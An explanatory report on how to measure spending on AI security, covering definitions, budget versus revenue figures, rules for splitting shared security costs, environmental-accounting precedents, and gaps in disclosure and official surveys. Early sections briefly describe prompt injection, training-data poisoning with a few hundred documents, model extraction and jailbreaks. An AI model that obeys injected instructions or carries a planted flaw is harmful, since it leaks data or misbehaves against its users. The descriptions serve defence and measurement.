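# Measuring Spending on AI Security, and Whether Cybersecurity Budgets Can Stand In for It

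## What securing an AI system means and what counts as spending on it

AI security is the protection of AI systems from attack, theft and tampering. Banks, hospitals, ministries and the companies that train AI models all pay for it, through software subscriptions, consultants' fees and the salaries of their own engineers. Nobody publishes a reliable total of this spending, and one would be hard to produce. Counting the firms that sell AI security is much easier than adding up what their customers pay, but researchers still had to devise their own method when the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned such a count. DSIT's *AI and Software Cyber Security Market Analysis*, published in 2025, reports that there was no existing approach to defining or measuring these firms.

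The gap exists partly because few organisations disclose what they spend on protecting AI, and partly because analysts define that spending differently. Two analysts can reach totals many times apart for the same company because only one counts the AI tools that guard its office network. Many analysts instead use general cybersecurity spending, meaning everything an organisation spends to protect its computers, networks and data, because better figures exist for it. Judging whether this substitute works first requires a definition of AI security spending.

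### What there is to protect

An AI system has more parts than the model itself. In their inventory of what an attacker might go after, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, include the model, its data, the computers it runs on and the functions it performs. For counting money, a slightly finer list is useful:

- Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model, without having paid to train it.
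- Training data, which may be confidential and which also shapes how the model behaves.
- Applications, the software through which people use a model, such as a customer-service chatbot.
- Agents, programs that use a model to take actions, for example reading email or making payments.
- The data centres and cloud accounts in which all of this runs.

The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a broader scope. It also covers supply chains and the other systems and data that an AI system relies on. This last category has no clear boundary. For example, a chatbot that looks up orders relies on the order database, which the company was probably paying to protect years before it had a chatbot.

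Three attacks come up throughout AI security. In prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into text that a model will read, and the model follows them as though its operator had written them. In data poisoning, an attacker changes what a model learns by controlling part of its training data. Model theft can mean breaking into a computer and copying the weights. It can also mean model extraction, the term Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) use in *Adversarial Machine Learning* for recovering details of a model's design or parameters, for instance by sending it many queries and studying the answers.

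*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 post on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an everyday example of prompt injection, in which a workplace assistant reveals sensitive information after summarising a web page that contains hidden instructions. On poisoning, the post cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden flaw in models of very different sizes.

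Some AI security spending looks like ordinary cybersecurity spending in the accounts. Protecting a file of model weights from theft, for example, takes access controls, encryption and monitoring, as it would for any other valuable file. Other spending looks unlike anything that existed a few years ago, because it pays for defences that only organisations with AI need, such as filters that screen documents for hidden instructions to a model.

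### AI security, AI for cybersecurity and AI safety

A bank's spending can illustrate all three terms. If the bank pays a testing firm to find out whether hidden text in an email could make its AI assistant reveal a customer's balance, that is AI security. If it buys a tool that uses machine learning to sort the thousands of alerts its network produces each day, that is AI for cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend any kind of computer system. The research company Gartner sells forecasts of this market under the name "AI-amplified security". If the bank checks whether its assistant gives bad debt advice to customers who ask in good faith, that is AI safety, the prevention of harm from what an AI system does, whether or not anyone attacks it.

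Confusing AI security with AI for cybersecurity distorts spending estimates the most. Software Strategies Blog (2026), relaying Gartner's forecasts, puts the "AI cybersecurity market" at $51.3 billion for 2026, of which $48.5 billion is for AI-amplified security and only about $2.8 billion is for securing AI. Quoting the total as spending on AI security therefore overstates it by a factor of about eighteen. Adding AI-amplified security to a general cybersecurity total would count it twice, because Software Strategies Blog reports that Gartner already includes it there.

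The two are hard to separate even one firm at a time. DSIT's researchers shortlisted 303 firms that might sell AI security and found usable website text for 268. Of these, 108 clearly offered protection for AI systems, while 147 mainly used AI to improve other security products. After the researchers dropped firms with no UK activity, 66 sellers of AI security remained, and DSIT classes 52 as hybrids that do both. A hybrid firm's total revenue does not show how much came from protecting AI.

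Megas and colleagues add defence against attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing fraudulent emails. A company that trains its staff to spot such emails is spending more because of AI, but the training doesn't protect any particular AI system, so it belongs under general cybersecurity.

The line between security and safety is less clear, and sources disagree about where to draw it. Lin and colleagues distinguish the two by intent, with security covering deliberate attacks and safety covering unintended harm. On their account, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, while a medical system can be well protected against data theft but unsafe because of bias. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners define both terms inconsistently, and its own definition of AI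 security includes "ensuring AI accountability". Under that wording, spending on a system that records who approved each model change might well count as security spending, even if the system isn't meant to guard against attackers.

Testing a chatbot for jailbreaks fits the definitions of both security and safety. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the person typing the prompts, intended to get around restrictions on what the model may produce. Because someone is attacking the system, Lin and colleagues list defence against jailbreaks under security. But the restrictions are mostly there to stop the model from helping people do harm, and Lin and colleagues list content filters among the mechanisms of safety. They also note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use of AI as a safety matter. In practice, the same testers may try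 to extract both customer records and instructions for a weapon from a chatbot, then send the client one invoice. An analyst can count that invoice as security spending or safety spending, or split it between the two, as long as the full amount is not counted under both.

Labels are a poor guide to which spending counts as security. In 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, according to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), refocused it on national security and crime. An analyst who sorted budgets by name would have reclassified the institute's whole budget from safety to security that year, including the money for any work that had not changed. *The Conscience Fallacy* also argues that much of the content of AI companies' safety frameworks is really security, because it enforces boundaries that the developer has drawn. If so, sorting by name would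 also count some security spending as safety spending.

### Five kinds of money

Even if everyone agreed on what AI security is, "spending" would still be ambiguous, because published figures describe at least five different things. A budget is what an organisation plans to spend in a period. Actual expenditure is what it pays out. Supplier revenue is what sellers record as income from customers. Venture capital is money investors put into a young company in return for part-ownership. An announced commitment is a public promise of future spending, often spread over several years.

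A hypothetical purchase shows how these overlap. In January a hospital group announces that it will spend $3 million on "secure AI" over three years, and it budgets $1 million for the first year. At the start of July it pays a startup $600,000 in advance for a three-year subscription to a prompt-injection filter, and it buys nothing else that year. The startup spreads the income over the 36-month contract, so its accounts for the calendar year show six months' worth, or $100,000. In the autumn, investors attracted by the contract put $20 million into the startup.

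| Kind of money | Where an analyst would find it | First-year figure |
|---|---|---|
| Announced commitment | The hospital's press release | $3,000,000 |
| Budget | The hospital's annual plan | $1,000,000 |
| Actual expenditure | The hospital's payments | $600,000 |
| Supplier revenue | The startup's accounts | $100,000 |
| Venture capital | News of the funding round | $20,000,000 |

The commitment, the budget and the expenditure all include the hospital's $600,000, and the revenue figure includes $100,000 of it again. An analyst who added all five figures would report $24.7 million for a purchase of $600,000.

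Most of that excess is venture capital, which came from investors rather than the hospital. It pays for the startup's engineers and salespeople while the startup looks for customers, and the amount reflects what investors expect to happen. Software Strategies Blog counted $790 million raised by six security startups in 11 weeks of 2026, and compared it with a Gartner estimate of about $3 billion for the year's entire market for securing AI. The funding equals about a quarter of the market estimate, but that doesn't mean those six firms account for a quarter of what customers spend. Similarly, about half of the 14 specialist UK firms in DSIT's study had raised outside investment, totalling £82 million between 2019 and 2024, but that sum doesn't directly measure their sales.

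Supplier revenue is a closer measure of spending, but it can count the same purchase twice. If the hospital had bought its filter through a reseller, both the reseller and the startup would have recorded revenue from it. Economists avoid this double counting by using gross value added, roughly a firm's revenue minus what it pays other firms for goods and services. DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) uses it alongside revenue to measure the sector's contribution to the economy. Revenue may also be recorded in a different country from the spending. Of the 66 firms selling AI security in the UK, 48% have their headquarters there and 38% in the United States. When a British hospital pays an American supplier, its expenditure may well be recorded as American revenue, depending on how the supplier keeps its books.

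Of the five, actual spending by whoever builds or runs the AI system comes closest to showing how much people spend on protecting AI. Payments to suppliers are only part of that spending.

Staff time also counts as spending on AI security. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 providers of AI security about what they sell. Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, was the dominant service. Threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack and how, appeared often, and some firms sold training and consultancy. A company with the right staff can do all of this itself, and then no supplier records a sale. If an engineer who costs her employer $200,000 a year spends one day a week attacking the company's own chatbot, the company is spending $40,000 a year on AI security. That spending appears only in the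 payroll, where it looks like any other salary.

Figures for product sales leave out this work. Gartner (2026) describes its market for securing AI as a range of software and platforms. About a tenth of its 2026 total is for AI governance platforms, which a strict definition would exclude because they have as much to do with responsible use and regulation as with attackers. Leaving out the work makes the figure too low, including the governance platforms makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

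### What a proxy can be asked to do

A proxy is a quantity people measure in place of one they cannot measure. A park keeper who wants to know how many people visit might count the cars in the car park. The keeper needs to know the number of visitors per car to estimate the total, but not to tell whether this summer was busier than last, provided that ratio has not changed. Comparing two parks this way is riskier, because one may be next to a railway station and get more of its visitors by train.

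General cybersecurity spending can serve as a proxy for AI security spending in the same three ways. If *C* is what an organisation spends on cybersecurity in general, *S* is what it spends on AI security, and *k* is the ratio of *S* to *C*, then *S* = *k* × *C*. Each of the three uses requires *k* to meet a different condition.

To give the amount, an analyst needs the value of *k* itself, which is the hardest of the three to supply. Gartner's *Forecast* (Upadhyay, Canales and colleagues, 2025) projected that the world would spend $244 billion on information security in 2026. Not all of that protects AI, and general figures seldom show how much does. Gartner (2026) divides Australian security spending into network security, services and software, with no line for AI, even though it attributes growth in software spending partly to the need to secure AI.

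An analyst can track the trend without knowing *k*, as long as *k* is constant. If cybersecurity spending grows by 10% and *k* doesn't change, AI security spending also grows by 10%. If *k* doubles over the same period, AI security spending grows by 120%, and the proxy misses nearly all of the increase.

Cybersecurity budgets can rank firms or countries by their AI security spending only if *k* is similar enough across them. An insurer might spend $100 million a year on cybersecurity and devote 1% of it to AI security, while a software company built around its own models spends $10 million and devotes 30%. The insurer's cybersecurity budget is ten times as large, but it spends $1 million on AI security and the software company spends $3 million.

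## Security measures that protect AI and other systems at once

Claiming that an insurer devotes 1% of its security budget to AI requires knowing which spending protects AI. This is easy to determine for a prompt-injection filter but much harder for a login system, because the same system controls who can open the payroll, read customers' emails or copy the model weights. Spending that protects both AI and other systems is a shared cost. Spending is AI-specific if it would not occur without the organisation's AI systems.

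Many of the costs of securing AI are shared with other systems. The OECD post *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* warns, for instance, that weak identity controls or excessive permissions create security gaps when an AI system connects to outside tools and databases. A company's defence of its agents therefore includes the identity system it bought for its staff. Because the company paid one price for both kinds of protection, no audit could find the agents' share, and any division of the price depends on a rule the analyst chooses.

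### Three rules for one budget

Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on security. It spends $1 million of this on AI-specific measures, namely filters and testers who attack the firm's chatbot. The other $9 million pays for login systems, firewalls and monitoring staff. AI makes up 20% of the firm's IT spending.

Under the AI-specific rule, an analyst counts only the $1 million. Under the proportional rule, the analyst adds AI's share of the remaining costs, which gives $1 million + 20% × $9 million = $2.8 million. Under the stand-alone rule, the analyst counts what the firm would spend if it had only its AI to protect. The firm's accounts don't show that amount, so the analyst has to estimate it. This example assumes $6 million, which is well above $2.8 million because some security costs, such as overnight staffing, barely shrink with the size of the firm.

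| Rule | AI security spending | Share of the security budget (*k*) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | $1 million | 10% | How much more does the firm spend on security because it has AI? |
| Proportional | $2.8 million | 28% | How much of the security bill should the AI projects carry? |
| Stand-alone | $6 million | 60% | What would it cost to protect this AI in a firm that had nothing else? |

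Each of these figures suits a different decision, and none is the true one. A manager deciding whether the firm's AI is worth its cost needs the AI-specific figure, because the firm would pay the rest of the security bill with or without the AI. A finance department that charges security to the projects using it needs the proportional figure. The stand-alone figure would suit a startup that plans to run similar AI and has no existing security to build on.

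The rules also differ in whether the amounts they assign to AI and to other systems add up to the firm's $10 million budget. The firm would spend $9 million on security if it had no AI and $6 million if it had only its AI, so $1 million is specific to AI and $4 million is specific to its other systems. Counting only specific spending leaves $5 million unassigned, while adding the two stand-alone costs gives $15 million. Only the proportional rule divides the budget exactly, into $2.8 million for AI and $7.2 million for other systems, so it is the natural choice for splitting a national cybersecurity total between AI and everything else.

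Its weakness is that the proportion is arbitrary. AI hardware is expensive, so AI could easily be 20% of the firm's IT spending but only 5% of its user accounts. Splitting the $9 million by share of accounts instead of share of spending lowers the result from $2.8 million to $1.45 million. The calculation also treats the whole $9 million as shared. If $4 million of it protects only shop tills and warehouse scanners, the analyst should remove that first, which lowers the $2.8 million result to $2 million.

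### Four hard cases

**A firewall around a GPU cluster.** A GPU cluster is a group of linked computers built around graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. If the cluster is used only for AI, all three rules count the firewall's full price, even if the firm also uses the same product to protect other systems. The rules give different results when the cluster is also used for other work. Suppose the firewall costs $100,000 a year, and engineers use the cluster for AI 70% of the time and for crash simulations the rest. If the firm would have bought the firewall for the simulations anyway, the AI-specific rule counts nothing, the proportional rule counts $70,000 and the stand-alone rule counts $100,000.

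**Access control on a dataset.** A hospital that has restricted access to its patient records for years starts training a diagnostic model on them. The existing controls add nothing to AI-specific spending, but a new log that records every change to the training data, so that staff can detect poisoning, counts in full. The proportional rule needs a measure of use, such as how often the model's engineers open the records compared with doctors. Under the stand-alone rule, both the controls and the log count.

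The reverse case makes trends harder to track. Suppose a retailer assembles a dataset only to train a model, so the dataset's access control counts as AI-specific. A year later, the marketing department starts using the same data and would need the control even without the model. AI-specific spending then falls by the full cost of the control, although the retailer still pays the same amount and the data is just as well protected.

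A company that rents computers from a cloud provider also pays for the provider's guards, encryption and monitoring, usually without seeing a separate price for them. If the company rents the computers only for AI, that protection is AI-specific, but its cost is unknown. An analyst could assume that the provider spends 4% of its revenue on security, so a $5 million bill would include $200,000 for security. To apply the stand-alone rule, the analyst must also decide whether the imagined AI-only company would still rent computers. If it had to guard its own machines, it would lose the savings from sharing a provider's defences with thousands of other customers.

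**Post-quantum encryption** is a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The US post-quantum standards do not share these weaknesses. Both companies moved their own switch to post-quantum encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, and they plan to finish critical systems sooner.

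AI helped to bring this spending forward, but for most organisations it is a shared cost. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days earlier with seven other technology companies, supports US government guidance that organisations in general should switch. A bank with no AI would have to pay too. If the firm in the example spends an extra $2 million on the switch, its security budget grows by 20%, to $12 million. Its AI security spending stays at $1 million under the AI-specific rule and grows by 14%, to $3.2 million, under the proportional rule. An analyst who used budget growth to estimate growth in AI security spending would report 20%, which is too high under either rule.

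Anthropic and OpenAI are a special case because it is unclear what either would be without AI systems. Under a literal reading of the definition, all their security spending is AI-specific, including office door locks. An analyst could instead compare them with an ordinary software company of the same size. That company would also have to switch, so the AI-specific figure would exclude the cost of switching. Whichever comparison the analyst chooses, part of any jump in 2027 will be spending moved from later years, so projecting the jump forward would be a mistake.

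### How statisticians count environmental protection

Statisticians have faced a similar problem for decades in measuring what countries spend on protecting the environment. Eurostat's *Environmental protection expenditure accounts* (2017), a handbook from the EU's statistical office, limits the accounts to activities whose main purpose is to prevent, reduce or repair environmental damage. The accounts include sewage treatment but exclude car sharing, which may reduce pollution but has other purposes that compilers cannot separate from the environmental one. They also exclude purifying the air in a factory's clean room, because it serves the manufacturing process. Under the same test, AI security spending would include the full cost of a prompt-injection filter and exclude the company login system.

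Main purpose is hard to observe. It could mean what the buyer wanted, what the buyer declared, or what a law specified. Eurostat accepts that the test is partly subjective, changes over time and may not be comparable between countries. It therefore relies mainly on what it calls technical nature, meaning whether a product or activity is suited to reducing pollution, whatever the buyer intended.

Some products, such as low-sulphur fuel or mercury-free batteries, have another main purpose but are cleaner than the usual version. For these, Eurostat counts only the extra cost over an equivalent normal product. If a low-emission van costs €46,000 and an ordinary one €40,000, the accounts include €6,000. This rule is close to the AI-specific one and would work for AI security wherever protection is an optional extra. If a software company charges $30 a month for an AI assistant and $34 for the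 same assistant with a prompt-injection filter, the buyer of the filtered version spends $4 a month on AI security.

The method fails when the better product no longer costs more. McDowall and Fuchs (2025), in *Measuring the green economy*, point out that electric cars disappear from the spending figures as soon as they cost the same as conventional ones. The comparison product can also change. Condensing gas boilers once counted as green because they were more efficient than older boilers. The UK banned the older type in 2005, and McDowall and Fuchs argue that the relevant alternative is now a heat pump. They conclude that a fall in measured green activity can be a sign of progress. AI security figures could mislead in the same way. If the software company starts including the filter in the $30 assistant, measured spending drops from $4 to nothing, even though every customer now gets the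 protection.

The choice of rule can change an environmental total as much as it changes the firm's figure. De la Fuente and Pizarro (2025), in *Primary and secondary purpose*, a draft for the revision of the UN's environmental accounting standard, work through six outlays of 10 each. Counting only the four whose main purpose is environmental gives 40. Adding the other two at full value for each secondary environmental purpose gives 70, more than the 60 spent, because one of them serves two such purposes and is counted twice. Splitting every outlay among its purposes gives 60.

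Official environmental statistics already contain this kind of mismatch. *Integrated framework for environmental activity accounts* (Tudini, Ardi and Vandille, 2025) notes that the UN standard values cleaner products at their extra cost in spending accounts but at their full value in producer statistics. In AI security, an analyst who compared suppliers' total revenue with customers' extra spending would find a similar gap, even if both figures were accurate.

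Measuring extra cost also requires an expense that can be split. De la Fuente and Pizarro give the example of a bridge built higher because of climate change, where the added height has its own cost. In a forest planted both for timber and to absorb carbon, the same trees serve both purposes. A login system is more like the forest, because the same system protects AI and everything else behind it. For such cases they suggest fixed percentages as a fallback. They cite the EU's practice of counting 40% of a development project's budget toward an environmental theme, such as climate, when that theme is a significant but not the principal objective. AI intensity coefficients work the same way, attributing a set fraction of a broader total to AI. De la Fuente and Pizarro admit that the shares are somewhat arbitrary for individual items but expect the totals to be approximately right. That holds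 only if the errors roughly cancel, and if 40% is too high for most projects, the total will be too high as well.

Despite this experience, statisticians have not settled whether full cost and extra cost measure different concepts. The UN Statistics Division's *Meeting of the SEEA Central Framework Technical Committee* (2025) reports that the committee revising the standard asked for clarification on this point. The UN Statistics Division closed its consultation on the draft in April 2026, and the United Nations' *Global Consultation on the Initial List of Issues* lists March 2028 as the expected completion date for the whole revision. For AI security, the $10 million example suggests that the two concepts do differ, since one measures the extra cost of having AI and the other measures the full cost of protecting it.

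The environmental precedent fits AI security best where protection has its own price, as with the $4 filter. It fits shared costs badly, for two reasons. First, the extra cost of a low-emission van can be measured against an ordinary van, but nobody sells a cheaper login system that protects everything except AI. The extra cost of using an existing login system for AI may be close to zero, however much the AI depends on it. Second, technical nature is less informative. A catalytic converter reduces pollution in any car, but a firewall's design does not show whether it protects an AI model.

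These problems probably matter more for AI security than for the environment. Eurostat reports that in most countries the bulk of environmental protection products are services such as waste and wastewater management, whose purpose is fairly clear. In AI security, shared costs may well exceed AI-specific ones.

McDowall and Fuchs propose tagging each item with all its purposes instead of assigning it to one category, much as patent offices give one invention several codes. This approach would also work well for AI security spending. A firm could record its login system once, at full price, with tags for AI, payroll and customer data. Analysts could then see which costs were shared and apply whichever rule suited their question, though they would still need a basis for dividing the price. The firm would have to do the tagging itself, because an outsider cannot see which systems each measure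 protects.

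## Why companies and governments publish so little

Companies rarely disclose what they spend on security of any kind, and accounting standards don't require them to. A company that follows international standards can break down its costs by type, such as wages and depreciation, or by function, such as sales and administration, but neither breakdown has a separate line for security. By contrast, both US and international standards require companies to disclose how much research and development spending they charged as an expense during the year, so analysts can compare these figures without asking companies for them.

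### What disclosure laws require

Laws on cybersecurity disclosure mostly cover procedures and failures rather than spending. In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring listed companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees the work. The rules also required companies to report a serious attack, including its likely effect on their finances, within four business days of deciding that it would matter to investors. Companies didn't have to disclose their security budgets, so one spending $5 million a year and one spending $500 million could publish nearly the same description.

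In the European Union, much of the reporting goes to authorities instead of the public. *New perspectives on measuring cybersecurity* (Lange, Lesher and Benoit, 2024), a review for the OECD, notes that the EU's NIS2 directive makes operators of critical services notify authorities of incidents. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, also lets supervisors request an estimate of a firm's yearly costs and losses from major incidents. But a bank that spent heavily on protection and had no major incident would report zero.

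The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attacks such as data poisoning. A supplier can meet this requirement without disclosing what the work cost.

The public record these laws have created mainly covers incidents. Lange and colleagues report that data on breaches of personal information are publicly available in about 80% of the countries covered by the EU's data protection law. Even these figures are hard to compare because most privacy authorities use their own categories.

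### Secrecy and scattered costs

According to Lange and colleagues, most organisations do not want attackers to learn how well prepared they are. A single total would probably not help an attacker much. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, wrote in his 2019 letter to shareholders that the bank spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity, but hackers could not learn from that figure where its defences were weak.

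A figure for AI security could reveal more than an overall cybersecurity budget, because it may cover only one or two systems. If a retailer reported spending $20,000 a year to protect an agent that can issue refunds, attackers would know which system to target first. If a drug company suddenly reported a large bill for securing training data, competitors could infer that it was training a model. The OECD and European Commission paper *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies often withhold details of their AI investments when they consider them proprietary or strategic.

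Companies also gain little by publishing, because readers can't easily tell whether a high figure is good news. Lange and colleagues compare this problem to counting police officers. More police may reduce crime, but cities also hire more police when crime rises. Similarly, a company that doubles its security budget may be unusually careful or may have recently been hacked.

Even a company that wanted to publish its AI security spending might not know the amount. Suppose a bank's chatbot can move money between a customer's accounts. The security department pays testers $250,000 a year to attack it. The product team pays $200,000 for a prompt-injection filter as part of its bill for the chatbot software. The cloud team spends $300,000 on isolating the computers that run the model. A data engineer who costs the bank $200,000 a year spends half her time checking the training data for tampering,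 which adds $100,000. The bank's AI security spending is $850,000, but the security department's budget includes only $250,000 of it, or 29%. To find the rest, someone would have to ask three other teams how they use their money and time, and ask the software supplier what the filter costs.

A disclosure rule would therefore have to specify which teams' costs count and how to divide shared costs. Otherwise, companies would publish figures that nobody could compare.

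### What official surveys measure

Statistical offices can overcome some of this secrecy because they can often compel firms to answer and they keep individual answers confidential. Firms seem willing to disclose embarrassing information to them. In Eurostat's survey data for 2021, Lange and colleagues found that nearly one in five small firms and nearly two in five large ones reported at least one security incident. They argue that these shares would be lower if concealment were a major problem.

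However, most of the questions are about what firms do, and few are about what it costs. Eurostat's 2022 survey of computer use in businesses had a security module with 27 items, which Lange and colleagues reproduce in full. Firms say whether they use strong passwords, keep backups in a separate location, test their security, train their staff and have insurance against incidents. They also say whether their own employees or outside suppliers do the security work. They don't report any amounts of money, and no item mentions AI. A bakery that copies its accounts to an online folder and a carmaker with a duplicate data centre would both answer yes to the item on backups.

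The survey also leaves out finance and insurance, a serious gap for estimates of security spending because banks and insurers are frequent targets.

Statistics Canada does collect spending amounts. Its *Impact of cybercrime on Canadian businesses, 2023* (2024) reports that businesses with at least ten employees spent 11.0 billion Canadian dollars on preventing and detecting cybersecurity incidents in 2023, up from 9.7 billion in 2021. They spent a further 1.2 billion on recovering from incidents. The survey sampled 12,462 businesses, and 71% responded. According to an archived page for the 2022 edition of the agency's *Canadian Survey of Cyber Security and Cybercrime*, the law requires businesses to take part, which probably helps explain the high response rate.

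Salaries for employees who work on prevention or detection were the largest part of the 11.0 billion, at 3.8 billion, or about 35%. Software cost 2.9 billion, and consultants and contractors cost 1.9 billion. Suppliers' sales figures leave out these salaries. Salaries could make up a larger share of AI security spending, since companies that build their own models may well do more of the work themselves.

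Statistics Canada's figures also show how concentrated the spending is. Dividing each group's spending by its approximate number of businesses gives these averages, which include businesses that spent nothing:

| Size of business | Number of businesses | Spending on prevention and detection (Canadian dollars) | Average per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10 to 49 employees) | 170,000 | 2.6 billion | 15,000 |
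| Medium-sized (50 to 249) | 30,000 | 3.6 billion | 120,000 |
| Large (250 or more) | 5,000 | 4.8 billion | 960,000 |

Large businesses make up about 2% of all businesses but account for 44% of cybersecurity spending. AI security spending is probably even more concentrated, because few companies train large models. Statistical offices commonly withhold a figure when one or two firms make up most of it, since a reader could work out what those firms had reported. So even if a survey measured a country's AI security spending accurately, the statistical office might be unable to publish the result.

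The Canadian release breaks down spending by business size and by what businesses bought, but not by what they were protecting, so it gives no figure for protecting AI. It also excludes public administration. A separate 2022 survey, Statistics Canada's *Public Sector Survey of Cyber Security and Cybercrime*, covers public-sector investments in security measures and the cost of responding to incidents.

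Canada has shown that a statistical office can get businesses to report their security costs, though Lange and colleagues warn that these costs don't match well with how companies keep their accounts. A question about AI would be harder to answer, because a business that uses the AI assistant built into its office software may not know what the supplier spends on protecting it. The questionnaire would also need a rule for shared costs.

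### Whether respondents know the answer

Lange and colleagues found signs that firms' knowledge affects what they report. Across 92 observations grouped by country and firm size, each extra percentage point of firms that control access to their networks went with an extra 0.43 points of firms reporting an incident, even though access control should reduce incidents.

One possible explanation is that firms that rely more on digital technology both protect themselves more and get attacked more. Allowing for digital intensity reduced the figure only to 0.36. When Lange and colleagues instead allowed for whether firms had their own security staff, it fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They take this as some support for the idea that firms without such staff recognise fewer of their incidents and so report too few.

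The same bias could affect a survey of AI security spending. A company with an AI security team could list its tools and the hours its staff spend on them, while a company without one might write zero even if its product team was paying for a filter. The survey would then exaggerate the difference in their spending. Lange and colleagues consider survey answers about security practices more reliable than answers about incidents, so it may be better to ask first whether a company filters the documents its models read, and then what the filter costs.

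Many statistical offices already ask businesses whether they use AI. Fonteneau and colleagues point out that these surveys measure adoption but not yet investment. An office that also collected data on security spending could match the two sets of answers firm by firm and see whether businesses spend more on security after adopting AI. AI might not explain any difference between adopters and other businesses, because adopters are likely to use more digital technology of every kind and would need more protection anyway.

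### Why AI security is harder to measure than AI investment

Even total investment in AI is poorly measured, although it attracts far more attention than the cost of protecting AI. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 paper, published figures mix actual spending with budgets and promises. Some cover only research, while others include military uses.

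Estimates of AI investment in the European Union depend heavily on the method used. Fonteneau and colleagues cite AI Watch, a European Commission project, which put investment in 2020 at between €12.7 billion and €16 billion, up 20–28% in a year. Their own central estimate for 2023 is €257 billion. Even if the higher AI Watch figure had grown by 28% a year, it would have reached only about €34 billion by 2023, so most of the gap must come from differences in what the estimates include and how they are calculated.

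Fonteneau and colleagues list the obstacles to measuring AI investment, and several, including the lack of an agreed definition, are worse for AI security. An estimate of AI security spending depends on what counts as security as well as what counts as AI. A company that regards its fraud-detection software as ordinary statistics will leave out the cost of protecting it, however broadly it defines security.

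Separating AI from other technology is also harder. Fonteneau and colleagues cite robots with built-in AI, where the AI part of an investment is difficult to isolate. An engineer could at least identify which of the robot's components run a model and estimate what they cost, but nobody can split a login system shared by AI and other software that way.

Companies and governments like to announce that they are investing in AI, so analysts of AI investment have too many unreliable numbers to sort through. Analysts of AI security may have no numbers at all, because few organisations publicise what they spend on guarding model weights. Fonteneau and colleagues add that detailed data are even scarcer in sensitive sectors such as defence. In AI security, this scarcity extends beyond the military, since any organisation may regard information about its defences as sensitive.

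Other obstacles make it about equally hard to measure spending on AI and spending on protecting it. The money for both comes from many agencies, companies and investors. The technology also changes faster than statisticians can collect data. Statistics Canada gathered its figures for 2023 in early 2024 and published them that October, by which time the earliest spending was 21 months old. A delay like that matters much more for a budget that might double than for one that grows by a few per cent a year.

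One of the obstacles is less serious for AI security. Fonteneau and colleagues describe a debate among national accountants about how to value software, data and other assets that a company produces for its own use. The usual method is to add up the costs and then add a mark-up to approximate the market value, but accountants disagree about the right mark-up. Measuring spending on AI security requires only the costs, not the market value of a well-protected model.

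### What new statistics will add

Better figures on AI investment are coming, but slowly. In March 2025 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating figures such as gross domestic product. This edition is the first to treat AI as an asset, within a category for computer software. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates on this basis by 2029 or 2030, though they expect the most advanced statistical offices to attempt them earlier.

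These estimates probably won't show AI security separately. Suppose a company spends $10 million developing a model, including $500,000 for engineers who test its resistance to attack. If the model is valued by adding up its costs, the $500,000 becomes part of its recorded value. The guidance counts the cost of producing training data under data assets, so the cost of checking that data for poisoning might end up there. A yearly subscription to a prompt-injection filter would normally count as a running cost rather than investment. The company's AI security spending would be spread over three parts of the accounts, none of which would label it as AI security.

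International comparisons of AI policy face the same shortage of data. The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026) measures how far countries have carried out the OECD's recommendation on AI. It combines 28 AI-specific indicators under five headings: research and development, the AI ecosystem, governance, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. Security is not one of the headings. An indicator of security spending could fit under governance or research, but it would need comparable national figures, which neither Eurostat's 2022 module nor the published Canadian results provide.

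### What government budgets reveal

Governments publish more about their own spending than companies do, but they usually organise the figures by department or programme. In the United States, the White House's budget request for fiscal 2025 included about $13 billion for cybersecurity at civilian agencies. The Defense Department separately requested about $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities, which included operations against adversaries as well as protection of its own networks. The total, about $27.5 billion, is too broad even as a figure for general cybersecurity spending, and it doesn't show how much would protect AI.

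A yearly supplement to the US budget reports federal spending on computing research, with one category for AI and another for cybersecurity and privacy. A project on data poisoning could reasonably go in either. If an agency puts it under AI, an analyst who looks for AI security in the cybersecurity category will miss it.

A search for projects that involve both AI and security would mix work on securing AI with work that uses AI for cybersecurity. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has had projects of both kinds. It funded a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, which developed defences for models against inputs designed to fool them. It has also run the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair flaws in ordinary software.

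Researchers can avoid the official categories by counting individual projects. Fonteneau and colleagues describe a Brookings study that did this for US federal spending on AI. They also describe a study by the research organisation Eticas, which used data from several EU funding sources to estimate that €10 billion went to AI projects between 2014 and 2020. Searching the same kinds of records for terms such as "data poisoning" and "prompt injection" would be a good way to find research grants and specialised contracts, but it would miss cases where a government department protects a new chatbot with its existing firewall and security staff.

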